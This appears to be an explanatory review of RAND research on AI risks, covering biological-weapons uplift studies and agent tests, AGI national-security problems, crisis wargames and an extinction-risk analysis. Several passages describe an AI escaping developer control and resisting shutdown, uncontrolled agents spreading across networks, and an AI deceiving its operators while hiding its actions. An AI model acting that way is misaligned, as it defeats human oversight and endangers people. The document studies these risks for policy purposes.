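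Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further and argued that models released in 2024 had already made biological weapons more likely. In their view, safety assessments missed this because they used poor benchmarks and overstated the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill supposedly learned only in a laboratory. Their main counterexample was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examined efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they listed what makes a technical project succeed, and argued that a model can put all of it into words. They then talked with three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating a known virus.

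This argument has a gap because the conversations did not test whether a novice could successfully follow accurate guidance. The bomb-maker is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and making explosives is a different skill from growing viruses. Mouton and colleagues had cited the opposite case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological attacks failed because its members did not understand the bacterium they were using. But a good model could supply that knowledge.

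### The Global Risk Index

Like chatbots, biological tools could help an attacker. Scientists use these programs to design proteins or predict how a virus will change, and many of them are AI models trained on data such as gene and protein sequences. In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which sorts the tools by how much they might help someone do harm.

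For *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), researchers found 1,131 tools, 890 through a literature search and the rest through experts and targeted searches. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier and chose 57 for full analysis, covering eight kinds of work from protein engineering to vaccine design. They scored each tool on how useful its capabilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was. They rated 13 red, meaning that they recommend action, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should review them case by case. The other 29 need no immediate action.

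More than 60 percent of the red tools are open source, so nobody can recall them. Many biological tools also need only modest computing power, so export controls on advanced chips would do little to stop people from building new ones.

The red tools make up 23 percent of the 57, but the share among biological tools in general is probably much lower, because the researchers picked the 57 for being at the frontier. A red rating does not mean that anyone has misused the tool or could easily do so. The index is a way to decide which tools to test first, and Zakaria listed urgent testing of the priority tools among the next steps. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it covers. This prevents people from using it to find dangerous tools, but it also makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check.

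The index will soon be out of date, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated successor, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. RAND plans to publish summaries, share the detailed assessments with trusted governments, and offer developers a calculator for rating their own tools.

### Canary and the tests of AI agents

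Biological tools usually take expertise to operate, which limits who can misuse them. Canary, RAND's joint project with METR, has studied whether AI agents (language models that can run software and carry out multi-step tasks) are removing that limit. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven leading models. Many models picked a suitable tool about 80 percent of the time when a question described the function needed. All of them did worse when they had to infer the need from a realistic research scenario.

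The agents then tried to use two real tools on simplified tasks. They often succeeded, but most could not do so every time, frequently because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unattended. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents can handle many of the first steps and that researchers should now test agents' design abilities directly. The results do not show that an agent could design a weapon.

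In *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (RAND, 2026), CAST had already tested AI models on a task closer to physical laboratory work. Eight models had to use a simulated benchtop DNA-making machine to design sequences for a harmless fluorescent protein and for part of an influenza virus. According to a researcher's summary, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), models released before GPT-5 tended to overlook one necessary step, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably got everything right. The project also tested the harmless protein in a real laboratory, using a design by an agent running the older model o3. After minor changes to the agent's protocol, the bacteria glowed green as expected.

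In both studies, models from the big American companies often refused tasks that involved viruses. Four of the eight models in the DNA study refused every influenza request. But the researchers did not seriously try to get around the refusals, and they cautioned against treating them as effective protection.

This much testing is expensive if human experts must grade every answer. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried automatically grading models' instructions for common laboratory procedures in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. The models gave relevant instructions, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous check of the grader before relying on it. The Audacious Project, Canary's funder, says the partners have evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

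In RAND's July 2026 interview, Nevo said that models "couldn't really do much" when the evaluations began three years earlier, but could now use cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products" with no human involved. He added that they were getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own, which implies that they could not yet do so. Nevo did not name the models or the products, or say how often the attempts worked, so his account is harder to assess than the published studies.

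### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical work that RAND's planning study had left out. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Participants had safety training but no instruction in the tasks, which together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

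Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), but because only nine people finished, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is consistent with no effect but makes a tripling unlikely. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps, although both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

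These results count against the strongest version of Brent and McKelvey's argument, because the novices had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested and still mostly failed. But the results partly support their view of tacit knowledge. Five people completed the core tasks with no teacher and no AI, so it is possible to learn the skill alone.

The trial and RAND's agent tests can both be right, because the trial measured whether models helped beginners do laboratory work by hand, and the agent tests measured what models could do at a computer. GPT-5 also came out only in the trial's last weeks. Models in the trial frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences, but GPT-5 and its contemporaries later did this kind of design work reliably for CAST. Beginners who lack manual skill might not need it if they can order the work from a cloud laboratory, although the company running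 the laboratory can check its customers. A trial that gave novices current models and access to a cloud laboratory would settle more than any study so far.

### What RAND recommends

RAND's latest overall judgement is more measured than Nevo's interview might suggest. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra and colleagues proposed nine measures to restrict dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect misuse and deter attempts. One is tiered access to biological data, with the most easily misused datasets open only to legitimate scientists. This could slow research, because much of biology depends on open data. The benefit is also hard to estimate while it is so uncertain how much AI helps attackers.

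Other RAND advice depends less on that estimate. The RAND newsletter that announced the creation of CAST also featured a study of three catastrophic pandemics. The researchers recommended larger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners, and a system that can detect unknown pathogens. These measures would be useful whether a pathogen came from nature, a state laboratory or someone using a chatbot.

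### RAND and the US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023. NIST planned to give RAND a grant connected with the institute's work, which soon became controversial because of RAND's other donors. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, an unnamed AI policy professional complained that RAND was taking money from both Open Philanthropy and the government.

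On 14 December, leaders of the House science committee asked NIST for details of how it would award and oversee its funding, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). The press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety* (2023), names three Democrats and three Republicans as signatories of the bipartisan letter. NIST responded that it was "exploring options for a competitive process". A month later, Mouton and colleagues cited the committee's press release when they presented their red-team study as a step towards better tests.

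RAND also advised the institute publicly in September 2024, when it responded to a request for comment on NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing their models. *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) covered bounty programmes (rewards for outsiders who find problems), threat profiles (descriptions of likely attackers) and risk thresholds.

NIST issued a second draft on 15 January 2025. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed fuller guidance for companies across the AI supply chain and more detail on timing, and noted that several changes matched its own earlier feedback. Neither improvement relates to RAND's three topics, so they are not evidence that NIST took RAND's advice. Five days after NIST issued the draft, President Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted the guidance.

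## What does RAND say AGI could do to international security and human survival?

RAND associates AGI with other dangers besides biological weapons. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on five national security problems that AGI could create, and a month later Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. The paper is part of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023 and is now the division's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

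RAND researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive and what it will do. But they share the working assumption, which Mitre and Predd explain in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, that AI matching or exceeding human abilities is technically credible, so somebody should plan for it. A government that assumed the opposite and was wrong would have no ideas ready. That gives even people who think AGI is fairly unlikely a reason to prepare.

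### The five problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked senators what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people. A state with that model might find and exploit flaws in a rival's networks so quickly that the rival could not hit back in cyberspace. This is Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon", a sudden capability that gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage.

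AGI could also change the balance of power more slowly. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's work on military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. AGI might, for instance, favour forces that search over those that hide. If it made submarines much easier to find, a country that keeps its nuclear missiles at sea would be weaker, regardless of who built the AI.

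The two possibilities call for different strategies. A country worried about a wonder weapon wants to reach AGI first, while a country worried about slow adoption should probably spend more on training, procurement and reorganising its forces. Mitre and Predd do not say which possibility is more likely.

The next problem is the "malicious mentor", an AI that talks an amateur through making a dangerous weapon, such as a destructive computer virus. Mitre conceded that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, but added that AI agents may take over some of the practical steps. Research on biological weapons supports both points.

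AGI might also act on its own. Mitre described a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developer's control and operates across the internet. If its goals differed from what its designers intended, it could do harm nobody wanted, and it might resist being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its goals.

Finally, the race to build AGI could be dangerous even if nobody wins it. Mitre told the senators that what governments believe about a rival's progress could matter as much as the progress itself. A false report that China was months from a wonder weapon could push Washington into a military build-up, or worse, and a false report about an American lab could do the same in Beijing.

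Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that solving one problem can make another worse. Racing for a wonder weapon, for example, would probably make rivals more nervous. Giving many people access to powerful models would speed up adoption but might also help some of them do harm. Because a plan that did well on one problem could still be a bad plan, Mitre offered the five problems as a checklist for the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy.

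In a video released with the testimony, Mitre offered more practical advice for the government's national security staff. They should know what current AI systems can do, which is harder than it was with earlier military technologies because private companies are building this one. They should also try AI out on real military tasks, with enough computing power and with the people who would use it, and write plans for events such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. The advice is fairly modest given the dangers on the list, but its main attraction is that it doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

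### Would any of this cause a war?

Mitre later helped to write a more reassuring analysis. For a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, he and three RAND colleagues, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and Lily Hoak, looked for routes from AI to war. By RAND's summary, they examined these six:

- AI strengthens a state so much that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
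- Leaders attack a rival before AI can make it stronger.
- AI reduces the human and material cost of fighting, so war looks more acceptable.
- Economic and social upheaval tempts leaders to deflect anger abroad.
- An AI system takes a military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

Burdette and colleagues judged that none of these was likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons make aggression extremely risky, and human oversight and diplomatic channels catch some mistakes. The judgement covers only major wars, so it does not rule out AI causing smaller conflicts or worsening an existing crisis.

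It also depends on nuclear deterrence surviving. Mitre's wonder weapon disables an enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace, but the enemy would still have its nuclear missiles, which would give an attacker good reason to hesitate. An AI that could find every submarine or shut down a nuclear command system would remove much of that reason. Someone who expects AGI to be able to do this soon therefore has reason to worry more than Burdette and colleagues do.

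The possibility of an attack to stop a rival from getting AGI has received the most attention. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, provides a framework of the conditions that make such attacks more or less tempting. An attacker's leaders would have to believe that AGI was close and would transform the balance of power, and that bombing or sabotage could stop it for long enough to justify the risk of war. If the rival could rebuild its data centres, or had copies of the model elsewhere, the attack might buy only a few months.

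The danger could also change once somebody has AGI. Horowitz, Mitre and Predd helped edit *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on this question. Before AGI arrives, the country that is behind has a motive to strike, but afterwards the country in front might be tempted to use its advantage before others catch up. Policies for the two periods could conflict, because secrecy that protects a lead also leaves rivals guessing how large it is. Another RAND report used game theory to study the race and, according to RAND's newsletter, considered how states might cooperate to manage the risks.

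RAND researchers have also considered who would gain most from AGI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States gains most. In "Cold War 2", development is spread more widely and benefits American rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world decides to stop developing AGI after a large AI malfunction, according to RAND's newsletter.

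These futures support Mitre and Predd's point that AGI could redistribute power, but they also show that this alone doesn't determine which countries would gain. The United States is dominant in one future and under pressure in another. Pavel and colleagues offer the scenarios as possibilities to plan for, so the number that end well or badly for a country doesn't measure its chances.

### The "Day After AGI" games

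The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI uses games set in an imaginary crisis to test whether people have plans and how well those plans work. The games run on a platform called Infinite Potential. In late 2025 Rich Girven, who works on the games, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios. The centre has now run hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for groups of ten to 16 players, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and need no preparation. In many sessions, they play the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. The players receive intelligence reports, question an expert, discuss options and agree on a recommendation to the president. The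 story then moves forward, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record the discussion, and the researchers look for questions, missing capabilities and missing plans that come up repeatedly.

Smith and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times. It opens with a huge cyberattack that the government cannot trace. About a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks, for reasons nobody knows. Players wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses ruled out others. Many also thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second stage. They wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, backup communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

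Another scenario, "Two Moonshots", begins with China announcing a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks Washington for help. Girven reports that over six sessions, players repeatedly needed a credible way to check such a claim. Any government that depends on companies to tell it what their models can do lacks one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials, who played through a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic.

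The largest set of results concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Some played through an economic crisis, and others a scenario about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm the existing safety net. The researchers also collected the capabilities and plans players thought they would need if the economy, public trust in institutions and control of the technology all began to fail together. They concluded in November 2026 that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

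The games can't support that conclusion as a forecast, because the researchers wrote the disruption into the story. Players were reacting to mass unemployment, not estimating how likely it was, and running the game 26 times does not change this. The repeated runs do give better evidence about preparedness. If group after group looks for a plan to support displaced workers and can't find one, there may well be no such plan. But a player with two hours and no preparation might not know what plans an agency has, so RAND would need to check with the agency before concluding that none exists.

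Girven describes the games' aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. If they are right, officials who have already argued over whom to blame for an AI cyberattack may waste less time when one happens. The published results don't yet show that playing the games leads to better decisions later.

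The division's Forecasting Initiative asks many forecasters questions with a fixed closing date, lets them revise their answers as news arrives, and combines those answers into one probability. Anyone can later compare that probability with what happened. The method suits questions such as whether a government will pass a particular AI law by the end of the year. It is much less useful for estimating the chance that AGI will cause a war or human extinction, because there is no record of similar events to check the forecasters' judgement against.

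### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 the RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They deliberately set a high bar for extinction, excluding the collapse of civilisation however many people died, because survivors might rebuild. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it.

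RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. Their work was closer to a set of physical and biological estimates than to the simulations described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer thought some people would most likely survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and they would produce less soot than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs.

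The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimated that a few thousand could restore the species. But the team thought a deadlier attack was conceivable. The AI's main obstacle would then be communities that cut themselves off, which it would have to find and kill by other means.

Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the production of that much gas without anyone stopping it.

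Vermeer's team concluded that such an AI would need four things. It would have to aim to cause human extinction, since none of these scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. And it would have to keep running after the people who maintained its power supply and computers were dead.

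The team could not rule out extinction, but concluded that it would be extremely difficult to bring about. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer favours stronger safety measures and opposes shutting down AI research. The four conditions are useful for safety measures because they suggest what to watch for, such as an AI deceiving its operators, which would be a warning sign long before it had any means of killing everyone.

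The best objection comes from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, which argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI that had taken control of the world would have no reason to hurry. It could make some people kill others, as human rulers have done with simple weapons in many genocides, and it could search for survivors for as long as it liked. Isolated communities, a serious obstacle to an AI that must finish before humanity fights back, would be much less of one if humanity had permanently lost the ability to do so.

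This objection is a strong reply to the estimates about survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over. Most of the disagreement is about how likely a takeover is and whether anyone could reverse it, which counting warheads cannot settle. The objection also does not refute Vermeer's last condition, because an AI that needs people to run power stations has a reason to keep them alive unless robots can do that work.

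Vermeer's strict definition of extinction also excludes a world in which AI permanently ruled over the surviving humans, since the species would still exist. Most people would regard that as a catastrophe too.

### The assessment for the US government

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in October 2024, used a wider definition. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US government to assess dangers that could seriously set back civilisation, and the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate paid RAND to do the work. RAND's Homeland Security Research Division, not Global and Emerging Risks, produced the report through a federally funded centre it runs (RAND, 2024).

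Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues looked at six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Besides deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, the stability of societies and what people are able to do. They would count an AI disaster that wrecked governments and economies even if it killed relatively few people, whereas Vermeer's team would have excluded it.

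RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) concludes that total risk has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade. It expects the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall, while human activity appears to be increasing the other risks. The report could not estimate with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change. It also warns that the hazards affect one another, so AI could matter a great deal by, for example, making a pandemic more likely, even if it never became an independent threat.

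The two studies address different questions, so their findings can both be true even though one sounds alarming and the other reassuring. AI could be very unlikely to kill every human being and still be making a global disaster more likely. Alvin Moon and Emily Lathrop worked on both studies.

### Lessons from older technologies and the courts

Vermeer's earlier paper, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), looked at how governments handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and compared each with AI. Which comparison fits best depends on what a government wants to control. Advanced chips are a little like nuclear material because they are physical, expensive and made in few places. A published model is more like encryption software, which spread despite American export controls because it was easy to copy.

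In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND guide, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors explained how people harmed by an AI system might sue its developer under existing law. They argued that developers who take too little care already face substantial legal risk, and that ignoring the industry's best safety practices would increase it. They also found much uncertainty, partly because the law varies between states and courts have decided few comparable cases. Liability is a weaker deterrent for very large disasters because a court cannot collect more than the company and its insurers can pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion accident has little extra financial reason to avoid a $500 billion one.
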